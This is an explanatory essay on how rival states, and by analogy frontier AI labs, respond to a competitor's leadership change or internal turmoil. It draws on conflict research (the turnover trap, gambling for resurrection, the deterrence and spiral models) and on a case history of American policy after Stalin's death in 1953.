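# How rival states and AI labs respond to a competitor's internal instability or leadership change

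## Why a rival's internal turmoil can endanger outsiders

When a state or company loses its leader, splits into factions or begins to fall apart, its rivals must choose whether to press their advantage, hold back or help. Political scientists have studied this choice mostly among states, because a government that is losing control at home may still be able to do great harm abroad. Frontier AI labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available, now face a similar choice when a competitor is in trouble.

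Internal turmoil can make a rival more dangerous, even though weaker rivals are often safer, because it tends to weaken the leaders before it weakens the weapons or technology they control. Warheads stay in their silos, and a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) stay on their servers, while it becomes unclear who has authority over them.

| Term | Meaning | Example among states | Example among AI labs |
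|---|---|---|---|
| Internal instability | Doubt about who commands a state or organisation, or whether anyone will obey its orders, after a succession, revolt, purge, mass resignation or collapse | The struggle over the Soviet leadership after Stalin died in 1953 | OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive and most employees threatened to leave |
| Pressure | Outside action that makes a rival's position worse, or threatens to | Iraq's invasion of revolutionary Iran in 1980 | A competitor hires away the researchers of a lab whose leadership is in dispute |
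| Accommodation | Outside action that eases a rival's position, from declining to exploit its weakness to giving aid or matching its concessions | American money to secure Soviet weapons after 1991 | A competitor declines to recruit from the troubled lab |
| Reassurance | A message or act meant to convince a rival that nobody will attack or exploit it if it shows restraint | American calls to China during the crisis of 2020-21, to say that no attack was coming | A competitor promises not to shorten its own safety tests while the troubled lab keeps to its own |

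### Four routes to disaster

A leader who expects to lose power soon has a reason to take risks that a secure leader would refuse. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection, or gambling for survival. The risk is bad on average, but the leader expects to fall anyway, so he loses little more if it fails. Chiozza and Goemans (2004), in *Avoiding Diversionary Targets*, explain that losing a war cannot take more time in office from a leader than he expected to have at peace. If he expected very little, even a small chance of victory and a longer tenure can make war the better bet for him, though the country suffers the full harm of a defeat. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, treat this as a problem of agency. Citizens struggle to hold a head of state to their wishes because he knows far more than they do about a foreign intervention. Goemans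 and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, show that a leader need not be deranged to choose a risky war, deriving that choice solely from his need to keep the loyalty of some of the people whose support he depends on.

The evidence does not fit this logic neatly. In that study and an earlier one, Chiozza and Goemans found that leaders at greater risk of losing office started fewer international crises and were targeted less often. They suggest that rivals see the danger and avoid confronting them, since a leader who would gain at home from a fight can hold out for better terms. But this explanation requires some such gain, and they found no sign that being targeted helped leaders stay in office.

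Turmoil can also leave nobody in control of dangerous assets. Guards may go unpaid, or two claimants may each believe they command the same missiles. Even when the chain of command is intact, forces can act without orders or by mistake. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), Pauly and McDermott recount that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba without Moscow's permission, and another U-2 accidentally strayed into Soviet airspace. They point out that leaders still choose how to respond to such incidents and may misjudge the intentions behind them. A government in internal conflict will probably produce more of these incidents, and outsiders will find it harder to tell which ones were ordered.

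The unstable side may also misread ordinary activity as an attack. A government that already fears a coup may see a routine exercise across the border as the start of an invasion and try to strike first. Van Evera, in *Military Power and the Causes of War*, calls a war that begins this way preemptive, and gives Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 as an example. Outsiders often don't realize that they are frightening anyone. The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Deterrence and Perception*, observes that statesmen generally think their own intentions are plain, especially when they don't want anyone's territory. In the autumn of 1950, American leaders did not mean to threaten China from a conquered North Korea and assumed that everyone knew this. The Chinese government, barely a year old, feared such a threat and entered the Korean War.

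Finally, the outsider may attack the unstable rival. Van Evera calls this opportunistic war, in which a state strikes first because it sees that doing so would bring victory. A rival's disorder creates such an opening, and an outsider that expects the rival to recover has a reason to hurry. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* shows that, under very broad conditions, some settlement exists that both sides would prefer to a costly fight. Turmoil makes it harder to agree on one that reflects the new balance of power. Outsiders cannot tell how strong or determined the new leaders are, and those leaders have good reason to exaggerate. The new leaders may also soon be replaced, and their promises would not bind their successors.

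### Why firmness and conciliation can both backfire

An outsider who wants to avoid these dangers gets contradictory advice. In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis described two ways governments blunder into war. *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, compares them.

In the spiral model, one government punishes another, believing that punishment will improve its behaviour. The target becomes frightened or offended and acts more aggressively. The first government decides that its punishment was too mild and adds more, until two sides with only minor differences are close to war. The remedy is conciliation. In the deterrence model, one government makes concessions, believing that they will satisfy the other. The other government concludes that its threats worked and makes new demands. When the conceding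 government finally stands firm, the other does not believe it, goes too far and starts a war. The remedy is to stand firm from the beginning. Because the policy that prevents war in one model causes it in the other, an outsider has to decide which kind of rival it is dealing with.

According to the MIT notes, firmness is safest against a state that knows it is the aggressor, because it will take any concession as weakness. Concessions are more dangerous when the rival's claim is illegitimate, when the rival is strong enough to think its threats extracted them, or when they increase its power to take more. Some of this favours accommodating a rival in turmoil. A weak government is less likely to think its threats won the concession, and a leader unsure of his own troops lacks the sense of security that the deterrence model assumes. But these criteria assume that the rival has a single set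 of aims. A divided government may contain one faction that would welcome help and another that would use the same help to rearm, and the outsider may not know which will win.

On Rovner's (2020) account, deliberate destabilisation works worst on a rival that is already unstable. *Give Instability a Chance?* examines "optimum instability", an idea from a RAND Corporation report near the end of the Cold War. The idea is that an adversary with some doubt about the safety of its nuclear forces should become cautious, spend its money on defence and waste energy on bureaucratic quarrels. Rovner doubts that anyone can find the right amount of instability, since that would mean reading foreign leaders' perceptions accurately as they change. He also thinks the method works best against secure leaders, because they can more easily back down. Leaders who fear enemies at home may ignore foreign pressure,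 or escalate to rally support.

Jervis's account of failed deterrence helps explain why a rival's internal turmoil can endanger outsiders. Deterrence works when challenging the status quo looks worse to a rival than accepting it, but defenders tend to think only about what the rival would lose by challenging it. They assume the rival is tempted by gains, when it may instead expect an intolerable future if it does nothing. Japan's leaders knew in 1941 that attacking Pearl Harbor meant war with the United States, but they attacked because they expected the alternative to be a drastic erosion of the position they had built up. An essay in The American Interest (2018) similarly argues that some of the most dangerous moments in great-power relations have come when an ambitious power's rise faltered early, adding fear of decline to the ambitions it formed in better years.

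A threat has to leave the other side something worth keeping. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling argues that "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the other person also believes that stopping will save him. If he expects to be shot either way, he has no reason to stop. The prospect of certain death, Schelling writes in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, "may stun him, but it gives him no choice." *The Art of Commitment* adds that an enemy who believes an attack is coming regardless will want to do what the threat was meant to prevent, and to do it sooner.

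Assurances are easier to give when a threat demands restraint than when it demands action, which Schelling calls compellence. A target told to stay put can see with each quiet day that restraint keeps it safe, but one told to act has to trust that a first concession will not bring a second demand. It also needs time and working institutions to comply. A government whose orders may be ignored can miss a deadline it fully accepts, and an outsider who mistakes this for defiance will punish it for something it could not do.

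### A worked example

Suppose a leader cares only about staying in office. His chance of surviving is 0.5 if he stays quiet and 0.3 if he gambles, say by starting a border war, so he stays quiet. Now suppose outsiders impose sanctions that cut his chance to 0.2 if he stays quiet but leave it at 0.3 if he starts the war. The war is no more promising than before, but it is now his better option. If outsiders instead make the war almost certain to fail, cutting his chance to 0.1 if he starts it and leaving it at 0.5 if he stays quiet, the advantage of staying quiet grows from 0.2 to 0.4.

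In general, write *q* for the chance of survival after staying quiet and *g* for the chance after gambling. The leader gambles when *g* is greater than *q*. If he is quiet to begin with, pressure that lowers *q* by *a* and *g* by *b* tips him into the gamble when

*a* − *b* > *q* − *g*.

The amount of pressure outsiders apply matters less than whether it affects a leader's figure for staying quiet, his figure for going to war, or both. If he starts at 0.5 for staying quiet and 0.3 for war, sanctions that take 0.15 from both leave him at 0.35 and 0.15, and he still stays quiet. The same applies to aid. Suppose sanctions have instead cut his figure for staying quiet to 0.2, below the 0.3 for war. Aid that adds 0.2 to both figures leaves war ahead, 0.5 to 0.4. Aid that would stop if he went to war raises only the figure for staying quiet, to 0.4, so he stays quiet.

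Schelling's assurance can be added to the same calculation. Let *r* be the leader's estimate of the chance that outsiders will remove him even if he behaves. His chance of surviving quietly is then *q*(1 − *r*). With the original figures, he stays quiet as long as *r* is below 0.4. A threat that cuts his chance of surviving by gambling to 0.1 raises that limit to 0.8, so a strong threat can make up for a good deal of distrust. But the threat can also create distrust. If it raises *r* to 0.9, his chance of surviving quietly is only 0.05, so he gambles even though that gives him only a 0.1 chance.

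The example counts only whether the leader keeps office, but most leaders also care about their country, their cause, or whether they will retire or be executed after losing power. Suppose keeping office is worth 1, losing it quietly is worth 0, and losing it after a failed gamble is worth −*c*. Under sanctions, the gamble is then worth 0.3 − 0.7*c* and staying quiet is worth 0.2, so any *c* above one seventh is enough to hold him back. The leader also acts on his own estimates, which may be badly wrong if he is frightened and has few honest advisers. Finally, the calculation assumes that someone is choosing, so it does not apply to a colonel who fires without orders or to an unguarded depot.

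An outsider who wants to lower *r* has to be believed, but a government planning an attack would also deny it. The usual answer is a costly signal, an act that a side with hostile intentions would lose too much by faking. Most research on such signals concerns threats. Slantchev, for instance, argues that threats in a crisis carry little weight without military measures to back them. The same reasoning applies to reassurance. Pulling troops back from a border gives up some of the advantage of surprise, which an attacker would want to keep. Words alone may also help. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, models threatened states that can rearm, find new allies or strike first, as well as back down or fight, and finds that even "cheap talk" between adversaries can change their beliefs about each other's intentions. A hostile statement risks provoking rearmament, new alliances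 or a first strike, so a mild one carries some information.

### How far the analogy with AI labs goes

Labs resemble states in the respects that drive most of this reasoning. They are rivals, they hide their progress and their plans, and they hold assets that could do harm in the wrong hands. Each route has a commercial version. A chief executive close to dismissal may release a powerful model before the safety tests are complete, in order to impress investors. Security staff may resign and leave the weights poorly guarded. A lab in disarray may take a competitor's planned launch for an attempt to finish it off, and cut its own testing in reply. Or the competitor may rush its own product out while the other lab is distracted. (Whether falling behind really makes AI developers take more risks is partly a question for experiments.)

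AI labs also differ greatly from rival states because they operate under enforceable law. A court can enforce a contract between two labs, while rival states mostly lack a way to make their promises binding. A regulator can also step in when a lab's management fails. But the law limits what a well-meaning competitor may offer. In the United States, for example, an agreement between two employers not to recruit each other's staff can break competition law, even if their reasons are good. Leaders also face different risks. A dismissed chief executive can usually expect another job, while a deposed dictator may expect prison or worse, so an executive has less reason to gamble desperately but also less to fear if a gamble fails.

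Staff can leave a lab far more easily than soldiers can leave an army or citizens a country. Outsiders can therefore put pressure on a lab unusually easily, since a few job offers can empty a department. Employees also have power over their own leaders, because a chief executive can do little if the researchers walk out. The effect on safety depends on who leaves. A lab will slow down if it loses the people building its next model, but it may keep the same pace if it loses the people testing it.

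Labs have no armies, so a lab that fears a competitor cannot respond with preemptive war. The closest it can come is to rush its own work and compete more aggressively for business. The risk that turmoil weakens control over dangerous assets applies to labs more directly, and in one respect it is worse. A stolen warhead is missing from the stockpile, but a thief can copy model weights and leave the original in place, so a lab in the middle of a leadership fight may take a long time to notice.

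## What the data say about new leaders, unrest and war

Political scientists can test some of these arguments against their records of the leaders, disputes and wars of most countries since the end of the First World War. Two of their findings seem at first to conflict. Disputes tend to be more dangerous under some kinds of new leader, but leaders who are likely to lose office start fewer crises than secure ones, and rivals challenge them less often.

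### The turnover trap

The raised risk of conflict after a leadership change is known as the turnover trap, after a paper by the political scientist Scott Wolford. *The Turnover Trap* (Wolford 2007) analyses a formal model of crisis bargaining in which one state may change its leader. In the model, successive leaders differ in resolve, meaning their willingness to bear the losses of a fight rather than give way, and only the leader knows how resolved he is.

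When a rival cannot tell whether a new leader is weak or strong, it has reason to try a threat or a troop movement, because a weak leader might make large concessions. The new leader expects this. If he gives way, he reveals his weakness and can expect more demands for as long as he rules, so even a leader who badly wants to avoid war acts tough. Strong leaders act tough too, so the rival learns little from the first show of defiance and may push harder. The leader's defiance and the rival's pressure both make war more likely, even though neither side wants it.

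Wars are still rare, even when new leaders bluster. The World's *The leftovers* (2021), a two-part article on this research, explains that the trap arises only if the leader expects to stay in office for some time and foreign governments are unsure what he will do. A reputation for toughness is of little use to a leader who is about to leave.

Wu, Licht and Wolford (2021), in *Same as the Old Boss?*, worked out which kinds of new leader are both secure in office and unfamiliar to rivals. A democratic leader from the same party as his predecessor is fairly secure, but rivals think they already know him. One from the opposition is just as secure and much less familiar. An autocrat who seized power is unfamiliar too, but he is busy with enemies at home and may not last, so testing him could be a waste of time. An autocrat who inherits his predecessor's supporters can expect a long rule, and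 rivals cannot judge him by the old regime because, unlike a democratic heir, he is free to change policy. The two dangerous types should therefore be democratic leaders from the opposition and autocrats who inherit their predecessor's supporters.

To test this, they measured how the probability of a dispute escalating changed over a leader's time in office, using strategic rivals (states with a lasting enmity) from 1918 to 2007. The probability fell over time, as the trap predicts, but only for the two types of leader they had singled out. A university press release, *Changes in political administration come with increased danger of international conflict* (2021), gives examples of both. Bashar al-Assad inherited Syria from his father in 2000, and outsiders at first saw him as a genteel, Western-educated doctor. In 2017 Donald Trump, a democratic newcomer, exchanged threats with Kim Jong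 Un, an autocratic heir.

A risk that stays level over a leader's tenure may be low or high throughout, so the result does not show that usurpers are safe to deal with. The trap is also only one route to war. An outsider may attack because it expects a new regime to collapse, as Iraq did with revolutionary Iran in 1980, rather than to test its resolve. Escalation involves both sides, so this measure cannot show whether the new leader or the rival pushed harder.

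Threats are easier to assign to one side. Atkinson, Jackson and Williford (2021), in *Rivalry, Uncertainty, and Militarized Compellent Threats*, studied threats of force meant to make the other side change its behaviour. They argue that long-standing rivals have a fair idea of each other's military strength, which usually changes slowly, but that a country's willingness to bear the burden of the rivalry can change suddenly. They expected more threats after a leadership change in either country, as the new leader tries to show resolve or the rival tries to test it. They report that the evidence supports this.

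Rivals may also care about how a new leader differs from the last one. In rivalries since the Second World War in which the target was a democracy, only leaders to the right of their predecessors faced a high initial risk of a militarised challenge, and that risk later fell. This evidence is directly about how rivals behave, and it suggests that being unknown is not enough to attract a challenge. A rival that expects a more hawkish opponent has reason to show firmness early, or to act before the new leader gains experience, while one that expects a more dovish opponent can look forward to better relations and has less reason to provoke the new leader. Left and right are a rough guide to hawkishness, and the pattern may not hold for dictators.

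When a challenge does come, new leaders are more inclined to resist. *Leadership transition, ally restraints, and target state resistance* (2025) covers disputes from 1920 to 2014 in which the target had allies committed to its defence. It reports that target states were significantly more likely to resist after a change of leader, and also when the leader had come to power irregularly, for instance by a coup. Allies also had a stronger restraining effect during these transitions. An outsider worried about a new leader's reaction may therefore do better to work through the leader's allies than to make threats. However, the sample leaves out challenges that never happened, and rivals may have avoided the leaders most certain to resist.

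### Waiting for a better opponent

An outsider has a reason to be patient if it expects a rival's leader to change soon. Schub (2020), in *When Prospective Leader Turnover Promotes Peace*, notes that enemies at peace have to spend money on arms to deter each other. If this cost is high enough and looks permanent, war can seem cheaper. Likely turnover makes the future cost uncertain, which Schub shows can favour peace even if the expected cost does not fall.

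An invented example shows why. Suppose a war would cost a state 50, while deterring its rival's present leader would cost 6 a year for ten years, or 60 in all. The state fights. Now suppose a new leader will take over after one year, and deterrence is then equally likely to cost 2 or 10 a year. The average is still 6. If the state waits, the first year costs 6. If deterrence then costs 2 a year, the remaining nine years cost another 18. If it costs 10 a year, peace would cost another 90, so the state fights at a cost of 50. The expected cost of waiting is 6 plus the average of 18 and 50, which is 40. Waiting has a lower expected cost than fighting now because the state can still fight later if deterrence turns out to cost 10 a year.

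Schub tested the argument on rivals, using military spending to measure how costly peace was and past leadership changes to measure how soon another might come. The second part of The World's *The leftovers* (2021) gives his estimate. When an adversary's military spending was high, two leadership changes in the past ten years lowered the yearly likelihood of going to war with it by about 2 percentage points, compared with none. When spending was low, turnover had no measurable effect. A 2-point drop in yearly risk, from 3% to 1% for instance, would lower the risk over ten years from about 26% to about 10%.

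This evidence concerns how an outsider behaves when it expects turnover, rather than after turnover has just happened, so it does not necessarily contradict the turnover trap. A state may leave an ageing leader alone and then test his successor. But two changes of leader in a decade are ordinary in a democracy, so the estimate may be of little use for understanding responses to a rival in the middle of a coup.

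Waiting also makes sense only if war would not become much more damaging. In the example, if the state would lose more than 70 instead of 50 by fighting the harsh successor, it does better to attack at once. A state in that position may even go to war with a leader known to prefer peace, to secure a settlement that a more hawkish successor could not undo. A possible change of leader therefore favours waiting when the successor might be better, but can favour attacking now when a hawk is widely expected.

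### Leaders about to fall

*Peace through Insecurity* (Chiozza and Goemans, 2003) found that insecure leaders start fewer crises, contrary to the idea that they gamble for survival. The study covered 1,364 leaders between 1919 and 1992, with one observation for each year a leader held office, 7,776 in all. It also found that leaders became more likely to lose office as the risk of a crisis rose, so starting one looked like a poor way to stay in power.

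Chiozza and Goemans's later work, on crises that outsiders began, covered 2,049 leaders from 166 countries between 1919 and 1999, with 9,306 yearly observations. They estimated the chance that a rival would target a leader in a given year, holding other conditions at typical values. Here, a "secure" leader's risk of losing office is one standard deviation below the median, and an "insecure" leader's is one standard deviation above it.

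| Type of government | Secure leader | Leader at median risk | Insecure leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracy | 7.5% | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| Mixed regime | 16.1% | 5.2% | 1.2% |
| Parliamentary democracy | 23.1% | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Presidential democracy | 22.3% | 8.1% | 2.1% |

The gap between the first and last columns is about 90% or more in every row. The levels are less reliable, because the overall estimates, which do not hold a leader's security fixed, put the yearly chance below 1% for all four types of government. The table also assumes that insecurity has the same effect everywhere. When Chiozza and Goemans examined each type separately, the effect was clear for democracies taken together, with a *p*-value of 0.007, meaning that a result this strong would occur about 7 times in 1,000 if insecurity made no difference. The *p*-values were 0.366 for autocrats and 0.792 for elected presidents,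 so neither effect could be distinguished from zero. The 0.3% in the table is therefore weak evidence that rivals leave an insecure dictator alone.

The usual explanation, that rivals avoid a leader with a motive to fight, is known as strategic conflict avoidance. Chiozza and Goemans report that Leeds and Davis found something similar among 18 democracies between 1952 and 1988. Other states more often held back from starting disputes when a government's troubles at home made an aggressive response more likely. Chiozza and Goemans found no political benefit to leaders from being targeted, so they suggest two other explanations. One is that a defeated leader may face exile, prison or death as well as the loss of office, so gambling on a fight could be more dangerous for him than the theory assumes. The other is that an insecure leader may convey resolve more easily, because few people would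 risk an already insecure career on a fight they did not mean to win. If so, other states have more reason to believe a threat from an insecure leader than the same threat from a secure one.

These results can be reconciled with the turnover trap, because new leaders are usually insecure as well as unknown. With insecurity held constant, a leader who had survived three years was roughly 50% to 65% less likely to be a target than one who had survived one year. But new leaders were also more likely to lose office, which made rivals less likely to target them, so the two effects partly cancelled out. Overall, the estimated yearly chance of being targeted was 1.3% after a month in office, 0.9% after a year and 0.8% after three. Leaders returning to office were about 22% to 39% more likely to be targets than first-timers, which fits the trap badly because rivals should already know them, although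 that estimate is shaky.

Civil war made leaders less secure, which by itself should have lowered the chance of a foreign challenge. But it also raised that chance directly, and the direct effect was larger. The overall coefficient implies that a civil war raises an otherwise typical autocrat's yearly chance of facing a foreign challenge from about 0.7% to about 1.7%. Outsiders may be wary of challenging a leader who needs a victory, but much less so when the country's army is busy at home.

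The most recent study, *Leadership Turnover, Domestic Constraints, and International Conflict* (2026), examines ancient China and proposes that new rulers are constrained at home at first, whatever their absolute strength. That would be a third reason for trouble after a succession, besides a leader's unknown resolve and his wish to survive. A ruler constrained at home could be vulnerable even if his rivals knew exactly how determined he was.

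### Whether new leaders end old rivalries

A change of leader can also create an opportunity for peace. Earlier research linked the end of rivalries to leadership turnover and to changes in the groups whose support a leader needs. A new leader who doesn't depend on the previous leader's supporters has less reason to continue their disputes.

*A certain gamble* (2023), which covers rivalries that ended between 1919 and 2010, disputes this. It argues that the earlier research mixed up changes of leader or supporters with changes in a country's governing institutions. A new leader's friendliness may be insincere or may not outlast him, but institutional reform is hard to reverse, so a rival can take more of a risk on it. In these data, neither a change in a leader's support base nor irregular turnover affected whether a rivalry ended. Institutional reform in one country made the rivalry more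 likely to end, whatever the dispute was about and whether the reform led towards democracy, autocracy or neither.

Ending a rivalry requires both governments to act, so the finding concerns the outsider as much as the reforming state. It suggests that outsiders respond to changes they expect to last. For example, adversaries of democracies made more cooperative gestures towards leaders to the left of their predecessors, but only as those leaders spent longer in office. The adversaries may have been waiting to see whether a dovish leader could win public support, or avoiding early gestures that would embarrass the leader at home.

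There is less evidence on whether outsiders change how much practical help they give. Mehrl (2025), in *Arming the new Sheriff in Town*, compared leadership changes with arms orders between countries worldwide and found no support for the expectation that new leaders alter those orders. Arms sales go mostly to friendly governments, so this is weak evidence about aid to an enemy.

### Why these results are hard to apply

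Leaders often fall for reasons that also cause wars. An economic collapse, for example, may both bring down a government and tempt its neighbour to attack, making the government's fall look like the cause of the attack. One solution is to study rulers who died naturally, since the timing of their deaths has little to do with politics. Opalo, in *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe*, describes how Kokkonen and Sundell did this for monarchs in 28 European states over 800 years. They found that succession substantially raised the risk of civil war. Together with the finding that civil war attracts foreign challenges, this suggests that a ruler's death could lead to international conflict by first causing a civil war, though nobody has shown the whole sequence in a single set of cases.

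Chiozza and Goemans deal with the problem by estimating the risk of losing office and the risk of being a target together. This method requires a variable that affects one risk without directly affecting the other. They assume, for instance, that a leader's age and the outcome of his country's past conflicts affect whether he stays in power but do not directly make an attack more likely. The assumption about past conflicts is doubtful. According to Atkinson and colleagues, Pakistan went to war with India in 1965 partly because it thought that defeat by China in 1962 had left India unable or unwilling to defend Kashmir.

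The same difficulty arises with leaders who lose power during a war. *A Competing Risks Model of War Termination and Leader Change* (Quiroz Flores, 2012) models the timing of wars' ends and leadership changes together. Its results imply that any claim that a new leader shortens a war must account for the war's effect on who holds power and for differences between political systems.

The data contain little evidence of what leaders chose not to do. Wu and Wolford (2018), in *Leaders, States, and Reputations*, point out that this biases the data against showing the harm a bad reputation does, because a leader who would suffer badly for backing down tries to avoid situations where he might have to. Similarly, a small number of attacks on insecure leaders cannot show that attacking them would be safe, since rivals may have avoided the attacks they thought were dangerous.

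Averages can also hide the cases that matter most. Chiozza and Goemans note that their method cannot fit a curved effect of insecurity, which earlier theory predicted. If leaders turn reckless only when they are almost certain to fall, a straight-line estimate would miss that pattern. The two researchers also record only whether a rival targeted a leader in a crisis that year, so a brief confrontation counts the same as an invasion. They treat a country without a settled government (an interregnum) as a mixed regime, so a collapsed state falls in the same category as a flawed but working democracy.

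Nuclear powers are even rarer in these records. Most of the records begin between 1918 and 1920, about 25 years before nuclear weapons existed, and only nine states have such weapons today. Very few of those states have been through a violent succession or a collapse, so no regression can estimate how their rivals' choices affected the danger.

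## The American response to Stalin's death in 1953

Joseph Stalin was the first leader of a nuclear-armed state to die in office. Declassified papers show that American officials argued over whether to exploit the succession at once, wait for the new leaders to quarrel, or find out if those leaders wanted better relations.

### What Washington knew

Stalin died in Moscow on the evening of 5 March 1953, a day after the Soviet authorities announced his stroke (Langbart 2018, *Cold War Humor 1953*). American officials had long expected to exploit his death. The Psychological Strategy Board coordinated American propaganda and covert persuasion, and its *Psychological Operations Plan for the Exploitation of Stalin's Passing from Power* (1952) was nearly a year old when he died. But in January 1953 the State Department was still drafting a paper that the plan called for.

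American officials knew much less about Stalin's successors than about Stalin. Georgi Malenkov became premier, Lavrenti Beria took charge of the police and Vyacheslav Molotov ran foreign policy. In *Probable Consequences of the Death of Stalin* (1953), finished on 9 March, CIA analysts expected the new leaders to keep Stalin's policies and his hostility to the West. They also thought the new leaders would fear an attack while they consolidated power, would find it harder to back down without Stalin's prestige, and might react more strongly to Western moves.

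The forecast of continuity proved wrong within a month. On 10 April, an official named Hugh Farley complained in *CIA Estimate of "Probable Consequences of the Death of Stalin"* (1953) that the analysts had written "almost certainly" and the opposite had happened. He thought they had very little information and had relied on a dogmatic climate of opinion. The intelligence staff of the Joint Chiefs had been more pessimistic than the analysts, and had wanted to warn that Stalin's successors might not wish to avoid a general war.

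### Exploit the succession now or later

C. D. Jackson, President Eisenhower's adviser on psychological warfare, wanted to act at once and proposed that Eisenhower give a speech inviting the Soviet, British and French foreign ministers to a conference. Emmet Hughes explained to the president in *Diplomatic and Propaganda Situation Created by Stalin's Death* that the invitation would confront the new leaders with a decision they were not ready to make. If they refused, the United States would win a propaganda victory, and if they accepted, it could press its case before they had regained their composure. Outside advisers told the CIA that the shock of Stalin's death was a "unique vulnerability" that would fade with time.

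Charles Bohlen, one of the State Department's leading Soviet specialists, disagreed. He thought fear was holding the new leaders together and that their quarrels would take weeks or months to appear. The British and French would also need to agree to a conference, and announcing one would slow work on the European Defence Community (EDC), a planned joint army through which West Germany would rearm.

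As Hughes summarised it, Bohlen's case for waiting was that American silence would add to the strain on the Soviet leaders while their disputes grew. In practice, this meant not exploiting the succession for the moment. From Moscow, this would have looked the same whether Washington was being considerate or waiting for a better opening.

The National Security Council (1953) discussed the question on 11 March. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, agreed that Stalin's death was an opportunity and wanted to encourage nationalism in Eastern Europe to loosen Soviet control. But he compared the moment to a family funeral, and thought it better to wait until the mourners had gone home and read the will before trying to set them against each other. He thought an early attack might unite the Soviet side and divide the West. He also warned that a conference on German unity would ruin the EDC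 and might bring down allied governments. Eisenhower shared his doubts about a conference and preferred to speak about raising living standards everywhere. The council told Jackson to draft an address on that theme.

Jackson's staff kept their larger aims. The Psychological Strategy Board's *Plan for Psychological Exploitation of Stalin's Death*, which the board approved on 23 April 1953, aimed to "foster any and all divisive forces" at the top of the Kremlin. It called for giving the leaders hard choices that would divide them, but ruled out threats and sabre-rattling, which might unite them. The planners hoped the campaign would end in open conflict inside the communist system. They treated a presidential speech offering peace as its centrepiece. Soviet leaders who suspected that the speech was part of such a campaign had good reason to doubt the offer, even if Eisenhower meant it.

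### Gestures from Moscow

In his oration at Stalin's funeral on 9 March, Malenkov promised international cooperation and trade, but also called for stronger armed forces and a struggle against enemies at home and abroad, The Charlotte News (1953) reported. On 15 March he said the Soviet Union could peacefully settle any dispute with any country, including the United States. Jacob Beam reported from Moscow on 20 March that the Soviet press had eased its "hate America" campaign, though he thought it too early to say the campaign had ended (*The Chargé in the Soviet Union (Beam) to the Department of State*, 1953).

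Communist public statements were a poor guide to what the leaders had already decided. On 26 March American monitors wrote in the *Far East Survey* (1953) that Chinese and North Korean broadcasts gave no discernible sign of changed intentions in the Korean War. A week earlier, according to documents Russia released in the 1990s, the Soviet government had approved letters urging Mao Zedong and Kim Il Sung to end the war. Within days of the monitors' report, the communist side agreed to exchange sick and wounded prisoners. It then partly accepted that prisoners could refuse to go home, the issue that had blocked an armistice.

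By 8 April the CIA (1953) had counted nine conciliatory Soviet steps abroad. Besides the moves on prisoners, they included talks on air safety near Berlin, agreement on a new United Nations secretary-general and the release of British and French civilians held in Korea. The analysts admitted that the new leaders had moved sooner and more vigorously than anyone had predicted, but saw no change in basic Soviet policy. They suggested that the leaders wanted a breathing space, an end to American rearmament and the defeat of the European Defence Community.

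None of these steps was good evidence that Soviet aims had changed, since a government that only wanted to gain time would have taken them too. The historian Isaac Deutscher, who welcomed the new tone, conceded in *Future Prospects* that the early gestures gave up no vital Soviet interest. The boldest reversal was domestic. The new leaders repudiated the "doctors' plot", a case concocted under Stalin against a group of physicians, and admitted that investigators had obtained the confessions illegally. This hurt the regime by casting doubt on decades of purge trials, but it gave foreigners better evidence of a struggle in the Kremlin than of Soviet aims in Germany.

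### What Eisenhower asked for

Eisenhower spoke on 16 April, a month later than Jackson had hoped. By then the Soviet government had made gestures of its own, so he was responding to them instead of taking it by surprise. In *The Chance for Peace* (Eisenhower, 1953), he measured the cost of the arms race in schools, hospitals and homes, and offered to put part of the savings from disarmament into a world aid fund. He said that the new Soviet leaders were free to break with Stalin's policies, but that only deeds would prove their sincerity.

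Eisenhower said that even a few specific deeds would impress him, such as signing a treaty to end the occupation of Austria or freeing prisoners still held from the Second World War. But he also asked for an armistice in Korea followed by free elections there, an end to attacks in Indochina and Malaya, a free and united Germany, and independence for Eastern Europe. He reaffirmed that West Germany should join the EDC, which Soviet diplomats were trying to prevent. A Soviet reader could fairly conclude that small concessions would earn goodwill, but that under the full settlement Moscow would lose its European empire and face a rearmed Germany allied with the West.

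| What Eisenhower asked for | What followed |
|---|---|
| Armistice in Korea, then elections to unite it | Armistice on 27 July 1953; no elections |
| End to attacks on Indochina and Malaya | A ceasefire in Indochina in 1954; the insurgency in Malaya continued |
| Austrian treaty | Signed in May 1955 |
| Release of prisoners from the Second World War | Some Germans freed from late 1953, the last large group in 1955-56 |
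| Free elections in a united Germany | Not until 1990 |
| Free choice of government in Eastern Europe | Not until 1989-90 |
| Disarmament under United Nations inspection | No agreement in the 1950s |

*Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, replied on 25 April. Bohlen (1953), by then ambassador in Moscow, reported its statement that Soviet leaders were ready for "serious, businesslike discussions". *Pravda* also complained that Eisenhower had not shown how the United States would do its share, so each government was now asking the other to prove itself first.

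### Churchill, Berlin and Beria

Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, wanted to test the Soviet mood in person. He had asked Eisenhower to postpone the speech, writing in *Prime Minister Churchill to President Eisenhower* that it would be a pity if "a sudden frost nipped spring in the bud". On 4 May he sent Eisenhower a draft message to Molotov proposing a visit to Moscow, according to the catalogue of the Churchill Archives Centre (1953). A week later he called publicly for an early conference of the leading powers. A newspaper report in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive, quotes him as saying that Russia had a right to feel assured that nothing like Hitler's invasion would happen again. He suggested drawing on the Locarno treaty of 1925, in which Britain had promised to help either France or Germany if the other attacked it. Eisenhower had only assured the Soviet leaders that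 the West was not aggressive, and Churchill was looking for an arrangement that would protect them if that changed.

On 17 June strikes and protests spread across East Germany, and Soviet troops crushed them. On 26 June Beria's colleagues arrested him. Churchill had a stroke the same month, and his friends who owned newspapers hid it from the public. In late July a writer in The Spectator (1953) remarked that the top level was out of action in Britain and out of sight in Moscow. The Western governments proposed talks on Germany between foreign ministers rather than heads of government, and the conference that met in Berlin in early 1954 failed to agree on German unity.

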